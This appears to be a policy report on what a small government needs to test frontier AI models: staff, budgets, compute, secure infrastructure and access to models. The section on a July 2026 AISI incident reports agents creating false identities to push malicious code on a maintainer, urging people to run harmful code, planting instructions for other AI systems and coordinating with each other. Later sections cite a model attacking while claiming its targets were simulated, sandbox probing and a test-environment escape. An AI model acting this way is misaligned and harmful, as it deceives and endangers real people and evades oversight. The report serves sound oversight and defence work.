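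Someone also has to understand tests for loss of control, which is when an AI system acts outside human direction. Most people with this experience are machine learning researchers who have read many transcripts, so one good recruit may be able to handle both these tests and the engineering.

Lawyers establish what the government can do with a finding and how strong the evidence has to be. They should join early, because engineers don't always think about what evidence a regulator may need to defend an order in court. The regulator's lawyer will want to know who ran the test, on which version of the model, and whether anyone kept the logs.

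Finally, the team needs someone who can write for ministers and avoid mismatches like the one between the two British letters on Mythos Preview. The writer has to understand the result and be senior enough to send a draft back, so being a good press officer is not enough.

### A staffing estimate

The estimate below uses round numbers to show how the size of a team depends on its tasks. Every input is an assumption:

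- Developers release 12 models a year that matter to the government.
- Reading the evidence on one model takes two person-weeks, including questions to the evaluators and a note for ministers.
- The government cares about four domains, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.
- Repeating the tests in one domain on one model takes six person-weeks, using a test environment that somebody has already built.
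- A member of staff works 40 weeks a year after leave, illness and training.
- Each domain needs two people who know it.

Reading about all 12 models takes 24 person-weeks a year (12 models × 2 weeks), or 0.6 of a full-time post at 40 working weeks a year. Repeating the tests in all four domains on all 12 models takes 288 person-weeks (12 models × 4 domains × 6 weeks), or 7.2 posts.

| Task | Person-weeks a year | Posts, by workload | People, at two per domain |
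|---|---|---|---|
| Read the evidence on 12 models | 24 | 0.6 | 8, for about three weeks each |
| Repeat cyber tests only, on 12 models | 72 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Repeat tests in four domains, on 3 models | 72 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Repeat tests in four domains, on 6 models | 144 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Repeat tests in four domains, on 12 models | 288 | 7.2 | 8 |

A small country has little reason to repeat every test on every model. If it tested only the three models that worried it most, there would be too little work to occupy two people. But two people cannot cover cyberattacks, viruses, nerve agents and loss of control, so the country needs eight specialists, with one expert and one backup for each subject.

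A second specialist in each domain makes gaps in cover much less likely. Suppose specialists stay for three years on average and take six months to replace. Each post is then empty for six months in every three and a half years, or one-seventh of the time. With one specialist per domain, a minister who asks about a new model's biology results would find nobody to answer about one day in seven. If departures are independent, the chance that all four domains are staffed on a given day is (6/7)^4, or 54 per cent. With two specialists per domain, it rises to (1 − (1/7)^2)^4, or 92 per cent.

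A second specialist can also disagree with the first. If a ministry has only one chemist, and that chemist is wrong about a synthesis route, no one else at the ministry can tell.

Workload, rather than the two-person rule, sets the size of a team that repeats every test. Testing all 12 models in four domains and reading the evidence on them takes 312 person-weeks, and eight people supply 320. If each test takes seven person-weeks rather than six, the total rises to 360 and the team needs nine people. The six-week estimate could easily be off by more than a week, especially in biology, where a test may involve volunteers in a laboratory. A government that plans to repeat every test should time a few trial runs before it sets its staff budget.

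Releases also bunch together. One model needs 24 person-weeks of testing across the four domains, so eight people could finish in three weeks if the work divides evenly. If three developers release models in the same fortnight, the last result will arrive about nine weeks after the team starts. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so a nine-week delay takes up a good part of the time a government has to prepare.

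The eight specialists can include the machine learning engineers and statisticians only if some of the eight can do two jobs. Adding a lawyer, a team leader and someone to write for ministers would bring the total to about 11. Designing new tests would require more staff.

A government that only reads evaluations can manage with a much smaller permanent staff. It might employ two or three people who know machine learning and statistics and borrow the other specialists for about three weeks a year each, but a biologist who thinks about AI for only three weeks a year will fall behind. Regular practice on old reports would help, as would a rule requiring the specialists' usual employers to release them for urgent cases.

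### Pay, hiring rules and turnover

Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very little tax to pay. That is good pay compared with most European professions, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. No ordinary government pay scale can close this gap, but some flexibility helps. The AI Security Institute has been able to pay more than normal civil service rates, while the Commission's pay scales are rigid.

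The institute can also offer recruits interesting work. It advertises priority access to top models, computing resources and a structure that lets it "operate like a startup". A country with no agreements with developers has less to offer a researcher who could work on the newest models elsewhere. It may have more success recruiting people who have other reasons to stay, such as family or a wish to work in public service after some years in a company.

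Slow hiring can lose candidates even when the job is attractive. Risto Uuk, who writes the newsletter on the AI Act and works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while the Commission processed their applications. The AI Office's search for a lead scientific adviser took especially long. Applications closed in December 2024, and the appointment of the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate became public about 19 months later, at the end of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* had already criticised the vacancy when the office was little more than 100 days old, and contrasted it with AISI's quick early hiring from frontier developers.

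Nationality rules shrink the pool further. AI Office staff must be EU citizens, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, described an unspoken political wish for a balance among the 27 member states. AISI says it can work with nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Transformer suggests this difference may be one reason AISI hired so much faster, even though only the EU had a law to enforce. A country of five million people that hires only its own citizens may have very few candidates for, say, a post testing whether AI models can help with chemical weapons.

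Security clearance limits how far a government can relax such rules. Some tests draw on secret knowledge about weapons, which governments normally share only with people they have vetted. Vetting can take months and is harder for foreigners. Most of the work does not need that knowledge, so a ministry can start new recruits on published reports and open-weight models while they are being vetted, and keep the classified work for a few people. At least two of these people should know biology or chemistry, because if only administrators are cleared, nobody with access to the classified material will be able to judge it.

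Secondments, in which an employee temporarily works for another organisation, can fill some gaps faster than recruitment. The EU already has a looser arrangement, in which its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the part of the Commission that contains the AI Office, and a panel of 60 independent AI experts advises both the office and national authorities. Borrowing a virologist from a public laboratory raises few problems, but borrowing an engineer from a frontier developer is riskier, even though that engineer may know the most. Someone who expects to return to a company in a year has a reason to treat it leniently, so the ministry should at least not assign such people to work on their employer's models or those of its close competitors.

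Turnover depends partly on the contracts governments choose. The European Commission's 2026 call offers an initial contract of one year, with extensions up to six years in total. In a fully staffed unit of 40 people on such contracts, an average of six or seven would have to leave each year even if nobody resigned. Some staff also resign to work elsewhere. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from AISI to the AI Office. Limited terms suit people who want a few years in government between other jobs, but the ministry may lose the only person who remembers why an old test result was unreliable.

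New teams can be easy to abolish. In early 2025, on the first day of the Trump administration, the US government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees on probation. Virtually everyone at the US institute was on probation because the institute was so new, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The administration later said it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived. Moving experienced officials into the team would not necessarily have protected it, since American civil servants can go back on probation when they transfer or, in some cases, are promoted to management. A government setting up a team can avoid the problem by writing longer notice periods into the first contracts and staggering start dates so that the contracts do not all end together.

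### How far AI tools reduce the numbers

Software already searches evaluation logs that are too long for a small team to read. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated company network. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so one full attempt can come to 75 million words, though much of this is the model rereading its own earlier work. If only 5 per cent is new text, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours for one attempt and 2,500 hours for ten, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. If an AI model searches the logs for shortcuts, crashes and signs that the tested model recognised the test, a specialist can spend a few days reading the suspicious passages and a random sample of the rest.

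AI can also help to build tests. Hyperdimensional predicted in early 2025 that the cost of developing evaluations could drop as AI systems learned to build them, perhaps to the point where a business could order a custom one. Since AI agents now write software well, much of the engineering in a new test environment should be getting cheaper. Someone still has to decide whether the environment resembles the danger the government fears.

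If such tools halved the labour of repeating a test, from six person-weeks to three, the full programme in the estimate would need 3.6 posts instead of 7.2. The government would still want eight people, two in each of four domains, because halving the staff would leave only one specialist per domain. It could use the time saved to test more models or to test each one more thoroughly.

An AI model might do some of the second specialist's work by checking the first one's reasoning. It would be less useful if the first specialist resigned, because the minister would then have nobody who could tell whether the model was right. The strongest models also come from the companies being evaluated, so a ministry should not rely on a developer's model alone to check that developer's test results. In biology and chemistry, where a small country will find it hardest to hire a second specialist, the public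 versions of these models may refuse to answer the first specialist's questions.

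## How much money, compute and secure infrastructure are needed?

Besides hiring specialists, a government has to pay for computing time and give them a safe place to run dangerous tests. Estimates of the cost run from tens of thousands of pounds to billions, mainly because people don't specify whether they mean the cost of training a model, running it or testing it. A testing body never has to train a frontier model, so the largest estimates do not apply to it.

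### Training, running and testing

Training builds a model from data, using thousands of specialised chips. In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski estimated that one training programme for the current generation of frontier models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they cited projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. The cost of hardware and energy for the final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

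The computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a developer could spend single-digit millions of dollars in 2026 to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. This is little help to an evaluation body, because it is concerned with new models.

The cost of running a model (inference) depends on how many people use it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would pay tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic machines to serve government departments and critical infrastructure. Testing a model costs much less because only a few copies run for a few weeks. In a study of cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, UK AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive.

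Testing a model requires spending on staff, test environments and security, on top of the cost of running it. Woodward and Rogoyski put "evaluation and talent" at tens of millions of dollars a year, which covers independent tests and a supply of people who can operate and adapt AI systems. They present their figures as orders of magnitude and don't break this one down, so a finance ministry can't tell from it whether to set aside $15 million or $80 million.

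| Activity | What the money buys | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One programme for a 2026 frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Training | A cluster of 100,000 chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Running | Domestic machines for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Running | One attempt at a cyber task, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
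| Testing | National evaluation capacity and skilled people | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

### The computing bill for one model

A simple formula gives the computing cost of testing one model:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt × set-ups

A set-up is one combination of tools, instructions, token limit and safeguards. For example, testers might use three set-ups: basic tools, the best tools they can build, and the best tools with the developer's safeguards switched on.

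The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that price, testing one model on 41 tasks (the size of ExploitBench), with ten attempts at each task in each of three set-ups, would cost 41 × 10 × 3 × £65 = £79,950, or about £80,000. Testing the 12 models a year in the staffing estimate would cost about £960,000.

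This estimate is probably too high for tasks like those in ExploitBench, since attacking a whole network usually takes longer than attacking a single flaw. At UK AISI's average of $10 per attempt, the same 1,230 attempts would cost $12,300.

For harder tests, £80,000 could be far too little. UK AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks rise by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of tasks at $10 an attempt, and each doubling adds five points. Reaching 60 per cent would take four doublings, raising the cost to $160 an attempt. If harder tests needed ten times as many tokens as the NCSC's, at the same price per token, testing one model would cost £800,000 and testing 12 would cost £9.6 million.

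Greater statistical precision is cheap by comparison. After ten attempts at one simulated network, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes 96 attempts (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1²). At £65 each, 96 attempts cost £6,240, compared with £650 for ten. A government about to order a company to withdraw a model should spend the extra £5,600 or so rather than rely on ten attempts. Testers can also avoid paying for precision they don't need by using optstop, a free tool from AISI that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are already precise or stable.

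### What the formula leaves out

Some of the largest costs are for people's time rather than computing. A human baseline, the results of skilled people on the same tasks, helps testers judge how impressive a model's score is. If each of 41 tasks takes an expert eight hours at £100 an hour, one expert costs £32,800 and three cost £98,400, which is more than the computing for one model. Testers can reuse the baseline for later models.

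Laboratory studies of how much a model helps novices with practical biology cost even more. Paying 100 volunteers £20 an hour for 40 hours would cost £80,000, excluding the laboratory, materials and supervisors. If the 11 permanent staff in the staffing estimate cost £100,000 each, including pensions and office space, they add £1.1 million a year, slightly more than the computing for 12 models.

Test environments also need replacing as models improve. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder networks with advice from the NCSC. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed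 every attempt, so Zero Energy can distinguish the older model from the two newer ones but cannot show which of the newer two is better. A government that budgets for a single test network may need another within the year.

### What governments spend

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, AISI, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That implies a budget of about $80 million for AISI. The gap in spending on tests is probably smaller than the gap in budgets, because AISI also funds outside research. It has offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI's wider effects on society, and it leads a £27 million research programme, funded with several partners, on aligning AI with human intentions.

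CAISI's record shows that $10 million can pay for useful tests, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3. The center can also draw on NIST, its much larger parent, so an independent body with the same budget might manage less. $10 million would not cover the £9.6 million computing bill for running longer tests on 12 models, let alone the staff. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, but money would not solve all of its problems. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

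Australia is a better comparison for a country without a frontier developer. In November 2025 it announced an AI safety institute with A$29.9 million in funding, compared with the UK's initial £100 million, according to the blog hey.paris. At two Australian dollars to the pound, the Australian commitment is worth about £15 million. If it had to last four years, the institute would have about £3.7 million a year. On the assumptions above, 11 staff and the computing for 12 models would cost £2.1 million of that, leaving about £1.6 million for baselines, laboratory work, new test environments and security.

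That much money could support a good programme in one or two domains. But the institute's job advertisements listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control, influence operations and broader risks to society. The institute would have to rely on other people's tests for much of this list.

### Hosting a large open-weight model

The developer of a closed model usually supplies the machines and charges by the token. A state that wants to test an open-weight model without sending its questions to an outside company has to buy or rent hardware.

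The main constraint is memory, because all of the model's parameters normally have to fit in the chips' memory at once. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The table shows how many chips it would fill if each had 192 gigabytes of memory, as some high-end AI chips do.

| Storage per parameter | Memory for the parameters | Chips needed |
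|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (2 bytes) | 5.6 terabytes | 30 |
| 8 bits (1 byte) | 2.8 terabytes | 15 |
| 4 bits (half a byte) | 1.4 terabytes | 8 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens at once, and each attempt run in parallel needs its own memory. Even at 4 bits, two eight-chip servers would be more sensible than one. If a server costs $500,000 and draws 15 kilowatts, the pair would cost $1 million and draw 30 kilowatts, which an ordinary data centre can easily supply.

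Storing parameters in fewer bits can weaken a model. If the developer publishes a model at 8 bits and a ministry tests a copy compressed to 4 bits, the ministry may underestimate what a better-equipped attacker could do with the 8-bit version.

Two servers would also be slow. If a full attempt produces five million tokens of new text at 50 tokens a second, it takes about 28 hours, and 1,230 attempts in sequence would take almost four years. If the servers could run 20 attempts at once without slowing down, the work would take about ten weeks. Renting the 16 chips for that time at $4 per chip per hour would cost about $110,000. Buying the servers would become cheaper only after about nine such rounds, even if electricity and maintenance were free. Renting therefore suits most small states better, unless the test questions are too secret for a commercial data centre.

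### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents access to the open internet to show what a capable attacker could do with the models. Both choices were common in evaluations of frontier models.

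On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the affected machines.

Staff then used software and expert readers to review all 122 runs, and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to other settings, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left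 behind.

In the most serious case, an agent created several false identities and used them to press the program's maintainer, who reviews proposed changes, to accept the malicious code. The maintainer refused. The agent also contacted people directly to persuade them to run harmful code, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

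The agents acted this way to complete the challenge. In some runs, an error in the instructions led an agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that earlier models needed such an instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with those models and did not revisit the decision soon enough. None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, the environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems, and none needed to, because AISI had already given them internet access.

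AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It announced on 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, that it could resume most of its evaluation work, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several teams had worked on the necessary changes with help from the NCSC:

- Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach.
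- Monitoring software watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Evaluators design tests on the assumption that a model may exceed its instructions. They limit the possible damage in advance and check that the intended solution works.

A government relying on AISI for advance warning could have lost up to nine weeks of preparation time.

### What containment requires

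Even with an $80 million budget and its own security team, AISI did not notice the unsanctioned activity for up to three days. The activity began on Saturday 25 July, and the alert came on Tuesday morning. Companies have had similar trouble. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said that Irregular had also recently reported incidents. In another July case, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

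Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. They are right about the technology, but a small body may not have enough people. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 40 weeks of 37.5 hours covers 1,500 of them, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes six people. That is more than half of an 11-person team. Attempts that take 28 hours could not be run only in office hours unless the team could pause them overnight. The national cyber security agency may already have staff on duty at night, so it may be better for the agency to watch the tests and stop them if necessary.

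Secure infrastructure needs more than a basic commercial alert system. In an exercise published three weeks before the incident, UK AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud platform. A basic commercial system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system recognised some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials. A body that bought only the basic system might take the lack of alerts as a sign that nothing was wrong.

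Free tools can reduce the cost. AISI has released parts of its research platform, software for isolating agents and a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox. But a small body still needs an engineer who can configure these tools and notice when they fail. In an AISI exercise published in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator despite the initial countermeasures. Newer models may also be more likely to overstep their instructions. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

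The security a test needs depends on what the model can do during it. A test in which the model only answers written questions needs little more than secure storage for dangerous answers. If the model can run code, the testers need an isolated network, where they can install in advance the software the model is likely to need. The model may score lower than it would with internet access, and the testers should report this limitation. They also need secure storage, because a successful cyber test can leave working attack code on their machines.

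A small body should give agents internet access only if it has strict limits on what they can reach, live monitoring, and someone available at all hours with authority to stop a run. If it can't afford both live monitoring and another round of agent tests, it should pay for the monitoring first.

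## What access to models is needed, and who can withdraw it?

A government that has hired specialists and built a secure test network still needs models to test. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides who can use it, which version they get and when. In 2026 the US government began making some of those decisions too.

### What each kind of access lets a government check

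Staff without access to a model can still read what its developer publishes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. A comparison like this can show that a developer has dropped a test or changed its method, but not whether the published results are correct.

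An ordinary account gives access to the public product. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, is more permissive in those fields. A ministry that tested Fable 5.1 would learn what the public can get from it and how hard its safeguards are to get past, but much less about the model's underlying ability, which refusals can hide. Anthropic also acknowledges that its filters block some harmless requests, so they might cause a low score even on a defensive task.

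To measure ability, testers need access to a model without its safeguards, which usually come in two layers. The developer can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. The model's training to refuse is harder to undo and requires a specially trained "helpful-only" version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using such a version to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A government should ask which safeguards were off in a test. It also needs the ordinary version if it wants to test the safeguards themselves.

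Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often hide it from ordinary users or show only a summary. Testers who can read all of it may see that a model recognised the test, looked for a shortcut or misunderstood the task. After the July incident, in which AI agents in an AISI test acted against real people, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An official who took the written reasoning at face value would have attributed the attacks to an honest misunderstanding. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning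 describes the situation as simulated.

Access to the weights, usually called white-box access, lets testers train the model further to bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't reveal. They can also search its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, even if it doesn't say so in its output. White-box access is therefore the best available check on the claim that a model is not hiding an ability, although the methods are too immature to settle the question. Developers have good reason to refuse it, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has warned that even the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). A small ministry would probably be an easier target. It could instead ask to run its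 tests on the developer's machines, so that the weights never leave the company.

Checking claims about the company rather than the model requires internal documents and conversations with staff. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, examined two such claims, that the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research and that AI had already done so during the model's development. Running the model on research tasks helps to check the first claim, but checking the second depends on records of how Anthropic's staff worked. Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 5.5 that internal measures show no sustained doubling of pace due to AI, which an outsider can't check without the underlying data. Interviews also help, since an engineer may know, for example, that a company ran a test four times and published the best result. But when a company shares documents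 voluntarily, it chooses which ones to share.

| Claim | Shallowest access that gives a useful check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "The product refuses to help with a nerve agent." | Public product | Whether a more skilled user could get past the safeguards |
| "The model cannot take over a small company's network." | Interface with safeguards removed | Whether better elicitation would succeed |
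| "The model did the task without cheating." | Written reasoning and logs | Whether the written reasons are the real ones |
| "The model is not hiding an ability." | Weights and internals | Whether current methods would find a hidden ability |
| "AI has not sped up our research." | Internal documents and staff | Whether the company has shared everything relevant |

A health ministry that advises hospitals on a product can do most of its work with the product itself. A government that may order a developer to withdraw a model should have access, directly or through someone it trusts, to the safeguards-off interface and the written reasoning.

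### Access before release

If testers find a fault before release, the developer can fix it, delaying the launch if necessary, before any attacker can use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. After release, a government can still warn banks and hospitals, and the developer of a closed model can tighten its filters, but attackers may already have begun to do damage.

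Early access is often short. METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. The eight specialists in the staffing estimate would need three weeks to test one model in all four domains, so they would have a third of the work left after 10 business days. A small team should therefore decide in advance which domain to test first and have its test environment ready. It should also repeat a few tests on the released version, in case the developer has changed the model or its safeguards.

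### Agreements that depend on goodwill

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. AISI has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research, but such memoranda normally record what the parties intend and provide no remedy if one of them stops cooperating.

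The terms of access matter even while everyone cooperates. METR tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text. A government should keep control of its own wording and let the developer comment only on factual errors and sensitive details. It should also settle in writing how many days of access it gets, which safeguards will be off, whether it can read the model's reasoning, and how much notice it will receive before access ends.

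Developers may start to ask outside testers for security controls in return for access. OpenAI has promised to recommend such controls to testers for higher-risk evaluations. The recommendations are not binding, but developers may offer only the lower-risk tests to a small body that cannot follow them.

A statutory right of access would be more secure than a memorandum, but another country's government could still forbid the developer to comply.

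### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, to any foreign person. The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski note that such customers usually have no contractual remedy.

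The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. Earlier controls had mostly concerned chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators saw the June order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. American officials had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of US software as an export. Officials published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies.

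Accounts of the reason differ. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way past the safeguards, which exposed abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic described a much milder problem, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, while the government's letter gave no details of its concern. With both models switched off, a ministry abroad could not try the technique and judge for itself.

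A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, Fable 5 became available internationally again with tighter safeguards. Results from any safeguard tests done before the order therefore applied to an older version.

AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, but British users were still affected. AISI itself had access to Mythos 5 by 25 July, when it was running the model in the cyber tests that went wrong.

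The US government kept a say in who could use new models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that an executive order in June created a standing process for official review of frontier models before release. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing CNBC, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners who received their most advanced models. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

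### The hold on UK testing in September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). However, AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)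 has sections on AISI's evaluations.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

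It isn't clear when the White House made the request. Butcher says it was why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1, which would put the request around the start of September. If so, AISI may have been able to test Astra because US agencies had already finished with it.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The usual figure of 17 days is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was about 40 days, counting from launch. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the change as allowing developers to share models with the UK before release, which they may still decline to do.

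### What AISI lost

AISI mainly lost the chance to examine models before release. It missed Mythos 5.1 and, if press reports are right, all three models released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links those three to the White House request. They were already on the market when the 17 days began. Two more releases followed during the hold: Sonnet 5.5, covered on 28 September in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026), and an update described in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026).

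| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to press reports |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | None, according to press reports |
| Sonnet 5.5 | About 28 September | Unclear |
| Update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 7 October | Unclear |

The most serious loss of access probably involved Opus 5.5. On every cyber test in its system card, the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was restricting to vetted organisations. Anyone could buy Opus 5.5 from 22 September, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would have had a model at least as good at hacking as the restricted one, by Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but for up to 19 days AISI may have been able to check this finding only with an ordinary customer's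 access.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside testers who examined the model before release. But METR's evaluation concerned AI research and did not assess the model's alignment, so it could not replace a British test of hacking ability or behaviour.

The loss was smaller than it looks because AISI had paused high-risk cyber testing after the July incident, and the pause lasted until at least 1 October. AISI therefore could not have made full use of the new models for the first seven of the 17 days, or of Mythos 5.1 for 30 of the 40 days.

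The delay still left defenders less time to prepare. If an open-weight model with similar hacking skills appears four to seven months after a closed one, 40 days is a fifth to a third of that period. Other governments that rely on AISI's warnings lose the same time, and they have even less influence in Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on privileged access. They suggest that it do more work that does not require it, such as developing Inspect, its open-source evaluation software.

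### Open-weight models as a fallback

Once a ministry has copied a model's weights onto its own machines, no foreign government can switch the model off. The developer can't change or retire that copy, and never sees the ministry's test questions. Practice is also cheap. UK AISI put the cost of a full attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated company network, at $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With the weights, staff can also learn white-box methods that developers of closed models seldom allow.

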